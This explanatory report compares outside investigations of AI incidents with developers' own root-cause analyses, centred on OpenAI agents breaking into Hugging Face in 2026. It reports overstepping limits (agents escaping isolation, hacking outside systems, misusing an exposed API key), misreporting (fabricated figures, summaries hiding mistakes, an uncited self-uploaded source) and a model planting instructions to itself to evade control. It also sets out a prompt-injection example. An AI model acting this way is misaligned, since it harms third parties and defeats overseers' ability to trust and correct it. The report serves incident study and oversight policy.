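# Required outside investigations after AI incidents, and what they add to the developer's own root-cause analysis

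## What happens after an AI incident, and what "added value" means

When an AI system causes harm or nearly does, the company that built it normally investigates the failure itself. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had built the agents and was testing their hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* carried the company's first explanation, that the models had become "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Five weeks later OpenAI, which had also built the isolation that failed to contain the agents, set out the causes at length in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

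OpenAI knows those systems better than any outsider does, but it also has more to lose than most from an unflattering answer. This raises the questions of whether outside investigators would have found anything that OpenAI's staff did not, and whether the law should require an outside investigation even if the company doesn't want one. The answers depend largely on what "investigation" means, since people use the word for several kinds of work.

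The term "AI incident" also needs defining. Broadly, it covers any event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure caused harm or nearly did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes them. The EU's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, define incidents by harm that has occurred. The broad definition is more useful for an inquiry into causes, because the same fault can injure someone one day and cause no harm the next.

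### Reporting, analysis, audit and investigation

An incident report records what happened, when and to whom. The developer, the business that deployed the system or a person harmed by it may submit one, either as a notice to a regulator or as an entry in a database. The EU and California already require developers to report certain serious incidents, but a notice rarely explains much. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the public databases rely on voluntary submissions and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Without that text, it can be hard to tell how an attacker fooled the agent, or whether there was an attacker.

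Root-cause analysis explains why an incident happened by looking for causes whose removal would prevent a repeat, and it lists remedies. The developer usually does the analysis because it holds the records. OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in is a typical example. It ends with a plan to harden the company's research network, monitor its agents' reasoning more widely and reorganise its response to incidents.

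A compliance audit is different from an incident investigation, although the same people often take part in both. An auditor checks whether an organisation followed stated rules or its own commitments, and produces an opinion or a list of departures. The auditor need not explain any incident. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is close to a compliance audit. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, examined claims by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about a warning threshold that the company applied to itself. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. That finding is useful, but it doesn't explain a failure. An organisation can also pass an audit and, within a week, have an accident of a kind that none of its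 rules covered.

An independent investigation looks for the causes of one incident, as a root-cause analysis does, but the developer neither employs nor directs the investigators. They produce findings on what happened and why, often with recommendations. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI take the investigators of plane crashes and chemical explosions as their model, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Those officials can compel evidence, order that records be preserved and tell the public what happened. Arnold and Llerena argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do this for AI.

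Most outside investigations of AI incidents are currently invited assessments, which the developer requests and whose terms it negotiates. After the July break-in, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, examined the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that they took no payment and that OpenAI could redact non-public information. They still needed OpenAI's permission to investigate. Later arrangements also vary in how far assessors depend on the developer's permission. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI will select which of its staff one group of assessors may speak to. The word "independent" in a title therefore means little unless readers know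 who set the scope (the questions, dates and systems that investigators may examine) and who controls access to records, models and staff.

### How a root-cause analysis proceeds

Suppose that an AI agent which answers a shop's e-mail sends one customer's address and order history to a stranger.

The investigators start by preserving evidence before routine deletion or a hurried repair destroys it. The central record for an agent is the transcript, which logs a single run, including the agent's actions, their results and often its chain of thought. They also need the agent's standing instructions, the model version and a list of the tools it could use. Sidhu and colleagues add the organisation's own records, such as design changes, approvals and the risks that managers had assumed would not arise. These records are easier to overlook because people don't usually think of them as part of the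 system.

Once the records are safe, the investigators build a timeline of what happened and who knew what at each point. In the shop's case, it might show that the stranger had sent the agent a message two minutes earlier ordering it to forward the customer's details, and that an automatic alert went to an inbox nobody read.

The investigators use the timeline to list contributing causes. Ezell and colleagues sort these into system factors (training data, standing instructions, the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encounters) and cognitive errors (faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted). The shop's code passed the text of e-mails to the model without any filter, which is a system factor. The hostile message is a contextual factor. The agent made a cognitive error when it mistook that message for an instruction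 from its employer. In this scheme, the cognitive error is closest to the harm but arises from the other factors, so an analysis that ends with "the agent misunderstood" leaves out what led to the misunderstanding.

Investigators then ask whether the failure would have happened without each candidate cause. With software, they can sometimes actually run this test, by replaying the case with a filter in place and checking whether the data still leave. OpenAI did something similar with its records from July. It concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is decent evidence about a missing safeguard, though OpenAI had improved the monitoring with hindsight. It does little to explain why the agents behaved as they did, and OpenAI wrote only that certain behaviour reinforced in training "may have contributed".

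The counterfactual test can also miss causes. If two hostile e-mails had reached the shop's agent and either would have been enough to cause the incident, removing only one would change nothing, and a careless analyst would conclude that neither was a cause. Investigators can address this by removing causes in combination, but the work grows quickly. Eight candidate causes make 28 pairs and 255 combinations of all sizes. In practice, investigators test a few and use judgement for the rest.

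The last step is choosing remedies, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, gives the example of an inquiry that stops at "the chatbot hallucinated". Poisoned training data, a hostile prompt or badly written standing instructions could each be the cause, and each needs a different repair. The right remedy also depends on why the agent acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate suspicious behaviour in AI models, contrasts a model that did something harmful for a benign reason with one that was deliberately subverting its developer. A simple text filter may be enough to fix the first model's behaviour, but the second model would find a way around it.

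### Where to stop asking why

The standard criticism of root-cause analysis is that its name implies a single root cause, when an incident can have several. The shop's agent leaked the data because it obeyed a stranger's e-mail, and it could do so because nobody had filtered the text. Perhaps the team had dropped the filter to meet a launch date, which management had set because a competitor was about to launch. All of these explanations can be true at once, and nothing in the chain marks one of them as the root, so whoever runs the inquiry decides where to stop.

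Most of the evidence on how people make that decision comes from hospitals, which borrowed the method from aviation and other dangerous industries. *The problem with root cause analysis*, a critique of hospital practice, describes teams that stop once they reach "a cause of mutual convenience", which may leave out anything the organisation feels unable to change. In one case it recounts, a cataract patient received the wrong lens. The hospital's inquiry blamed the presence of two lenses in the operating room and a failed double check. Its remedies were a protocol that stressed the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, this time one chosen by the surgeon.

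One such case proves little about the method in general, and there is little wider evidence. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, observes that the technique of asking "why" five times does not owe its popularity to any evidence that it works. A patient-safety primer, *Root Cause Analysis*, says that few data support the method's effectiveness. It adds that labelling some factors as "causes" can hide how the parts of a system interact, which is why some people prefer the term "systems analysis".

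Some of this criticism applies to a developer's analysis in particular. The hospital critique attributes problems to local teams' lack of independence and expertise, and supports the use of professional investigators. An independent investigation changes who decides where to stop looking for causes, but the outside team must still stop somewhere. A short contract or a narrow scope can lead it to settle on a convenient cause, just as embarrassment can lead a manager to do so.

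Investigators are strongly tempted to stop early when asking why leads back to a model's training. A large language model's behaviour comes from training on data or rewards, which adjusts a vast set of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well. An engineer can find and delete a faulty rule in an ordinary program, but these numbers contain no readable rule about obeying strangers' e-mails. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The direct counterfactual test for such a suspicion is an ablation, an experiment that removes one suspected cause, such as part of the training data, to see whether the behaviour disappears. An ablation can require training a model again, and METR's proposal for outside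 investigations reserves ablations for the most thorough inquiries, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### What outsiders could add

The added value of an outside investigation is whatever it contributes beyond the developer's analysis. Its four parts are new facts, corrected causes, changed remedies and justified trust.

New facts are events or records that the developer's inquiry missed. Some facts are new only to outsiders. If the developer knew something and kept it quiet, publishing it may be valuable to everyone else without improving the developer's understanding. Corrected causes are different explanations of the failure, which outsiders can reach even if they accept every fact in the developer's account. In the hospital, for instance, a better explanation of the first error would have had to allow for a surgeon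 choosing wrongly. Changed remedies are the most practical part. If the developer would have made the same repairs anyway, a corrected explanation has not yet made anyone safer, although it may matter a good deal to a court or to other developers.

When outside investigators find that the developer was right, the value they add is justified trust. Their agreement justifies trust only if they could have found that the developer was wrong and would have been free to publish that finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that trust can be partly justified. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can reasonably trust those conclusions more than Anthropic's word alone, but they cannot check them.

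New facts look like the easiest part to measure, because one can count them. There is even a way to estimate how many causes everyone has missed, which ecologists use for counting animals and call capture-recapture. Take some invented numbers. A developer finds 8 contributing causes of an incident and an outside team finds 6, of which 4 are on both lists. Together they know of 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 causes, and the outsiders have added 2. Now treat the outsiders' list as a sample of all the causes. The developer had found 4 of those 6, or two-thirds. If the developer's 8 causes are likewise two-thirds of the total, then the total is

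8 × 6 / 4 = 12,

and 2 causes remain that nobody has found.

The estimate is reliable only if one team's finding a cause makes the other team neither more nor less likely to find it. Suppose that the developer briefs the outsiders before they start, and all 6 of their causes turn out to be on its list. The estimate falls to 8 × 6 / 6 = 8, which implies that the developer found everything, although the outsiders may only have followed its briefing. Relying on the same data can also make the estimate too low, even if the teams never speak. If 10 further causes lie in training records that neither team opened, the estimate stays at 12 while the true total is 22. The estimate can also be too high. Outsiders whose scope limits them to an area that the developer barely examined might find only 1 cause on its list, which would raise the estimate to 48.

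The figure is unstable in any case because the counts are small (3 shared causes would give 16). The teams must also agree on what counts as one cause, which is doubtful given the difficulty of deciding where to stop tracing causes. The two inquiries into the July break-in were never independent. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and answered the outsiders' questions, and Wijk and colleagues state that their findings partly informed OpenAI's own report. The outside inquiry also covered mostly a single week. Contact between the teams tends to inflate the overlap and a narrow scope can shrink it, so counting the causes that both reports mention would not be a reliable way to estimate how many both missed.

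## The case for relying on developers and the outsiders they invite

Much of the AI industry would let a developer investigate its own incidents and decide for itself when outsiders should help. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it, because internal teams know their systems deeply. The Forum was writing about assessments of models in general, but its reasoning carries over to incidents. In full, the argument goes like this:

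1. The developer's staff know the system best and already hold the records.
2. They can start within hours and repair the system as they learn.
3. Staff speak more freely to colleagues than to outsiders, who may publish what they hear.
4. An internal inquiry keeps model details and open security weaknesses away from rivals and attackers.
5. Few outsiders have the skill to do the work.
6. A company that fails loses customers and faces lawsuits, so it already has good reason to find the true cause.
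7. Therefore the developer should run the analysis, and the law should not force an outside investigation on it.

Hardly anyone disputes that the developer should analyze the incident, but people disagree about whether anyone else should investigate when the developer doesn't want them to.

The claims about knowledge and speed have the best support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a typical case, in which the company saw failures that its pre-release tests had not captured during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, worked on the model's behaviour, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. An outside team would first have had to hear of the failures, agree terms and learn unfamiliar tools. The case is decent evidence that insiders can repair a system without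 waiting for outside help, but weaker evidence that they found the right cause, since the company both made the diagnosis and judged the repair.

Secrecy matters most when an incident exposes a security hole. Until someone fixes the hole, a full explanation of how agents escaped their isolation also serves as instructions for doing it again, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. That risk justifies controls on who sees the evidence and what they publish, but not obviously the exclusion of every outsider, since the METR and Redwood researchers accepted on-site work and redaction after the July break-in.

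The supply of skilled investigators is also a constraint. OpenAI wants outside investigators of critical incidents to have expertise in computer forensics, the analysis of models' chains of thought, and investigative technique, and probably few people have all three. But the shortage partly reflects how little work there has been for such people. A legal requirement would create demand for them, though there wouldn't be time to train them in its first year.

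The claim about candour is hard to judge from AI companies alone. An engineer who admits ignoring an alert risks less by telling a colleague than by telling someone who may publish the admission, but the colleague may report to the same manager. Aviation and other industries with compulsory investigators have much longer experience of how investigations affect candour.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The legal costs of such a suit give a company a strong reason to prevent the next incident, but also a reason not to write down that its managers knew of the danger, because the state's lawyers may read it.

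### Leaving the analysis wholly to the developer

In its purest form, this position relies on developers alone. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, came close to that view in September 2026, when they disagreed with a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports both men's remarks.

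Zuckerberg wrote that people won't want agents that "don't do what they ask", so developers have a natural incentive to build agents that do. As evidence, he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent over safety and security concerns without asking its rivals to do the same. Huang called safety "an engineering problem", according to Zee News' *Pace yourself vs Stop Frankenstein*. He argued that companies should build good test environments, hold back any product they lack confidence in and pause if they are losing control. "We don't need any new laws," he added. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) reports that later that month he also said a lab unable to control its systems should close.

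These remarks concern the pace of development and the need for new laws, not who should investigate an incident. Huang's rejection of new laws rules out a legal mandate, but a company could bring in outside investigators after every failure without contradicting either man. Two weeks later, Meta and Nvidia both signed a White House agreement that includes outside auditors. So it would be wrong to cite the two executives as opponents of outside investigation, although someone could extend their reasoning to oppose it.

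Zuckerberg's argument, if extended, depends on customers noticing the failure. The day after his post, OpenAI published a case they probably would have missed. An unreleased model had to list lakes above a certain size and cite a source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* recounts that the model worked out the right answer with a program, uploaded its own file to the internet and cited it without telling the user. A customer would have seen a correct answer with a source attached. The Hugging Face break-in is a more serious problem for the argument, because the victim wasn't using OpenAI's agents and no ordinary buyer could have seen an internal test going wrong.

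### OpenAI's rules for its own incidents

OpenAI released the lake case on 16 September 2026, along with five other cases and a procedure for handling them. The procedure, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, applies to "misalignment", which OpenAI defines broadly as behaviour at odds with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already listed steps for detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents.

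Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible incident, and senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The investigators ask what happened, what they still don't know, whether the incident affected anyone outside the company and whether the public should hear of it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. OpenAI would have treated the Hugging Face break-in as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so the incidents that matter most to outsiders have no deadline.

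The other five cases are a mixed collection:

- A model looking for earnings figures found an exposed API key (a credential that lets one program use another), used it without authorisation, still failed to get the figures and made them up.
- Agents with instructions to use only local files put them on a public file-hosting site so that they could share them.
- Models used a software repository as a message board.
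- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, several copies of the model wrote summaries that hid their mistakes from the user.
- An unreleased model slipped instructions to itself into the summaries that it used to continue its own work. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* puts the number of altered summaries at 27.

One of those self-addressed instructions told the model that it did "not answer to corporations or governments".

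These reports are good evidence that a developer can find and publish embarrassing failures without anyone forcing it to. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc. It now leans towards publishing even when it is unsure whether an incident is significant, according to the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny.

The dates reflect less well on OpenAI. The lake case appears to be the one that The Indian Express places in October 2025. OpenAI discovered it on 25 May 2026, about seven months later, and published it sixteen weeks after that. The company had no publication targets at the time, and an outside team might not have noticed the upload any sooner. But being able to start an investigation within hours helps only once somebody has noticed that something went wrong.

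OpenAI also chose which six cases to release, and said that they did not reflect the full range or severity of its incidents. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* points out that the company had acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after other people reported them. OpenAI staff had also known since the spring that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. The company decided not to disclose this because, it said, the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Under the new procedure, the wiki case might well have become public sooner, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to disclose it.

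### Adding invited assessments

OpenAI defends a version of this position that includes outsiders. In explaining why it invites them to test its models, it has written that they provide "additional protections against self-confirmation". OpenAI thus concedes that its own testing risks self-confirmation, which matters because people who know a system well tend to share assumptions about it and are unlikely to question them. The Frontier Model Forum likewise credits outside assessors with independent methods and fresh perspectives.

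The argument for invited assessment rests on the same premises about knowledge, speed and secrecy, and adds that a willing developer can correct for its own blind spots. It can show assessors material that it would fight to keep from a regulator, under a contract that protects its secrets, and no new legislation is needed. If this works, the public gets most of the benefit of an outside investigation without the drawbacks of compulsion, but whether it works depends on the terms developers actually offer.

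In September 2026 OpenAI published principles for longer outside assessments that do not depend on a product launch. Assessors may examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. They may also test its safeguards, check its tests for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and investigate critical incidents. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example of an incident where outside involvement had proved worthwhile. The company therefore accepts that outsiders can add something to its own root-cause analysis.

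Under the same principles, the two sides agree the scope in advance, and access is proportionate to the task and limited to protect intellectual property. Assessors must be qualified and independent, explain their methods, protect confidential information, recommend practical fixes and publish responsibly. Agreeing the scope in advance suits a test of one known safeguard better than an investigation of an incident. On the first day of an inquiry into the July break-in, nobody could have been sure whether the causes lay in the agents' training, in the isolation around them or in how staff responded to alerts.

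The White House gave outside assessment some official backing on 29 September, when President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

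In a post that ITPro quotes, OpenAI described its own undertaking as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". That wording describes something closer to a compliance audit than to an investigation. A company could keep such a promise by having an auditor check its controls every year, and still analyse every incident alone.

### The November agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations, whose staff would become "embedded assessors" inside the company. It presented the agreements partly as a way to support its commitments under the accord. The terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, differ a good deal between assessors.

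Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. Six people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. They will see selected models, including unreleased ones and checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). They will also see relevant training data, records of interventions in training, the monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI can also ask for redactions in Apollo's two public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

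Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo might be able to confirm this from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but readers would not know what information was missing.

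METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. It can sample the run's checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and records from the misalignment monitors, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. According to thezvi, METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and had given Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but have not yet agreed on its scope.

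Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended after the later stages of its training. It has access to selected models, the evaluations and their results, safety-case documents, and researchers who can provide context. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A follow-up assessment with broader access should take place in early 2027 and last about eight weeks.

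Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help debug them. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The episode supports the claim that skilled outsiders are scarce, but it also shows that a developer might end up employing the people it has invited to assess it.

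None of the four agreements sets up an investigation of a particular incident, even though OpenAI had named that as one of its four areas in September. Apollo and METR may well come across incidents in the records they see, and METR's terms expressly include failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, but neither has the task of explaining a particular incident. As thezvi observes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments either.

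### Who approves the people, the scope and the interviews

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several people who think the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She thinks interviews matter because employees point out what outsiders are missing. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors'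 teams in many cases.

Some of the criticism comes from people who worked on the earlier arrangements. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the July break-in, and OpenAI later fired him and two other safety researchers. He argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and are not simply hired for a specific task. According to thezvi, the stated grounds for the three dismissals involved improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they may make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell assessors. That would weaken invited assessment in particular, because it relies on staff talking openly to outsiders.

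OpenAI responds that embedded assessment is new and has no agreed standards. It says its rules balance deep access against security, confidentiality and oversight while protecting the assessors' independence, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally.

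These are reasonable grounds for a pilot. Slack presumably holds personal messages and many secrets unrelated to safety, and if outsiders could read all of it, staff might move their awkward conversations elsewhere. But the restrictions would hinder an incident investigation more than a test of a monitor. To learn why nobody read the alert about the shop's e-mail agent, investigators would need to read old internal messages or interview whoever set up the inbox, and nobody would have thought to put that person on a list of approved interviewees.

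Invited assessors also can't investigate an incident until the developer asks them to. OpenAI had decided that it did not need to disclose its agents' takeover of the German wiki, so it had little reason to ask an outsider to explain the incident.

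## The case for requiring an independent investigation

People can support requiring outside investigations, by law or contract, even if they think developers are honest. Companies sometimes misjudge an incident, as OpenAI arguably did with the German wiki, and no expert body has the power to overrule them.

However, several of the arguments for a mandate show only that outside investigators are useful, not that the law should require them. A company could bring them in voluntarily.

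### Narrow scopes and cheap causes

Some explanations of an incident cost a developer more than others. If the cause was a misconfigured test environment, the company changes a setting. If it was the model's training, the company may have to retrain the model or delay a product, and if managers ignored warnings, it may have to pay damages. These differences can distort an inquiry even when everyone is honest. As in the hospitals, people may stop at a convenient cause, and a developer that sets the inquiry's scope can exclude the more expensive explanations without quite meaning to.

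In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" or "misaligned". They argue that an inquiry that starts with why a model misbehaved could help the company defend itself, because it makes the incident look novel and unforeseeable. They would start with which managers made which decisions. For example, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after an alert revealed that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. The METR and Redwood researchers did not assess the company's safeguards, so their inquiry did not settle whether that decision was reasonable.

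This is a good reason to include management in the scope of any investigation, but Nguyen and colleagues overstate it by treating a model's behaviour as simply the product of human decisions. Bad management can explain why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they tried to break into another company. Much of the chronology comes from OpenAI's own report. Since the company had not hidden these facts, outsiders might add a different view of which ones count as causes in this case.

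Anthropic's experience partly supports the suspicion that developers favour causes that are cheap to fix. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises that should have had no internet connection. It described these incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude had apparently taken its targets for part of a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, which had relied on what Claude wrote in its chain of thought, and concluded that Claude had discounted considerable evidence that the internet was real. The first diagnosis was therefore the one that was cheaper to fix. But Anthropic blamed haste for the error and corrected it without a court order, before METR's invited investigation took place.

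The argument from incentives supports requiring an outside investigation, or at least not letting the developer choose its scope. A company could achieve much the same by signing a contract before any incident, on terms it can't change afterwards. However, the companies with the worst incentives are probably the least likely to sign.

### Shared assumptions, and comparisons between companies

The risk of self-confirmation, which OpenAI concedes, also affects how a company searches its own records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which staff believed that Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a set of transcripts from other runs that turned out to have internet access too. Staff noticed them only in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic attributes the miss to using AI agents to search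 quickly, so a mistaken belief about which runs had internet access may not be the whole explanation.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Even Anthropic didn't know about the fourth incident, which came to light because outsiders were about to look. But those outsiders had been invited, and someone who doesn't share the developer's assumptions is equally useful with or without a subpoena. This argument therefore supports involving outsiders, but not requiring it. Outsiders can also pick up blind spots from their tools. Hjalmar Wijk of METR analysed the agents' records using AI models similar to those involved in the July break-in. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue,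 watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, he found that the agents' reasoning often swayed the models he was using.

Comparing incidents across companies is harder when each developer decides whether to invite an investigator. A single developer sees a limited number of its own serious failures and can easily treat each as a one-off. All four of Anthropic's incidents, for instance, happened in exercises built by one outside partner. If that partner also worked for other developers, an investigator with records from all of them could check whether the same fault had occurred elsewhere, while Anthropic could check only its own records.

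Some AI companies already take part in outside comparisons voluntarily. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 drew on internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and according to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. But a company with an embarrassing record can decline to take part, which would make the industry look safer than it is. Requiring participation would help, although a duty to report incidents in a common format might be enough, since counting a company's incidents doesn't require the power to investigate each one.

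### Accounts that the public cannot check

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. If OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet, they write, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required disclosure. This claim is slightly too strong for OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had confirmed that its models were responsible. It fits Anthropic's case better, because nobody detected those break-ins when they happened.

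Researchers with no special access have since found evidence that was new to the public. They discovered nearly 20,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Senator Blumenthal's office). Fortune (2026) reported traces on other sites, including close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. On some text-sharing sites, agents had exchanged more than 100 messages while working together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. But the researchers could find only what the agents had left on the open web. To learn why the agents started doing this, and who at OpenAI knew, someone would have to read the company's internal records.

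An invited investigator can check an account that a company has published, but can do nothing about incidents the company never mentions. A power to investigate wouldn't help much with those either unless companies had to report them. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told an interviewer that he believed the July break-in was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting is still voluntary. He wants to require companies to report incidents and containment failures, which is a smaller demand than compulsory investigation and probably has to come first.

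### Access that depends on consent

The most direct argument for requiring an independent investigation is that a company that grants access can also withdraw it. Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to reassure outsiders about this. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company has given the researchers work laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk-assessment teams. It has also given up its right to block what METR publishes. Anthropic can still request removals in narrow categories such as customer data, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. The initial agreement for investigating the four break-ins runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

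Those are good terms. But "mutual agreement" means that Anthropic could refuse an extension in the seventh week, just as the evidence was becoming awkward, whereas a statutory investigator would not need the company's consent. This did not happen in the best-known case, in which OpenAI lengthened the July inquiry. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises and spent six.

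An organisation that needs a developer's consent to investigate may soften its criticism of one incident in the hope of investigating the next, even if the developer never withdraws consent. METR at least doesn't need developers' money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. That pays for staff and computing, but it doesn't give METR any right to see a developer's records.

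### METR's framework of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

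Investigators would begin by establishing what happened. According to The Decoder, METR wants to know which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were running and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. Investigators would also check whether the agents tried to deceive people and whether separate copies of a model worked together. This might take an afternoon for the shop's e-mail agent, but the July break-in involved roughly 1,200 agents on a shared message board, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

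Investigators would then search the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred while the model was learning. One password theft in a million training runs suggests something quite different from one in a hundred, even if only one theft ever affected an outside company.

METR also wants to know whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. A transcript can't show this because it records only one course of events, so investigators have to run the model again. Anthropic did this with its own incidents by restarting models partway through the original transcripts. One research model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on attacking in most of the reruns.

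To explain how the behaviour arose, investigators would examine the model's training, asking whether particular reinforcement learning runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether it had emerged suddenly. Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning in its worst incident and could not identify a single root cause. An outside team might therefore get everything METR asks for and still be unable to explain the behaviour.

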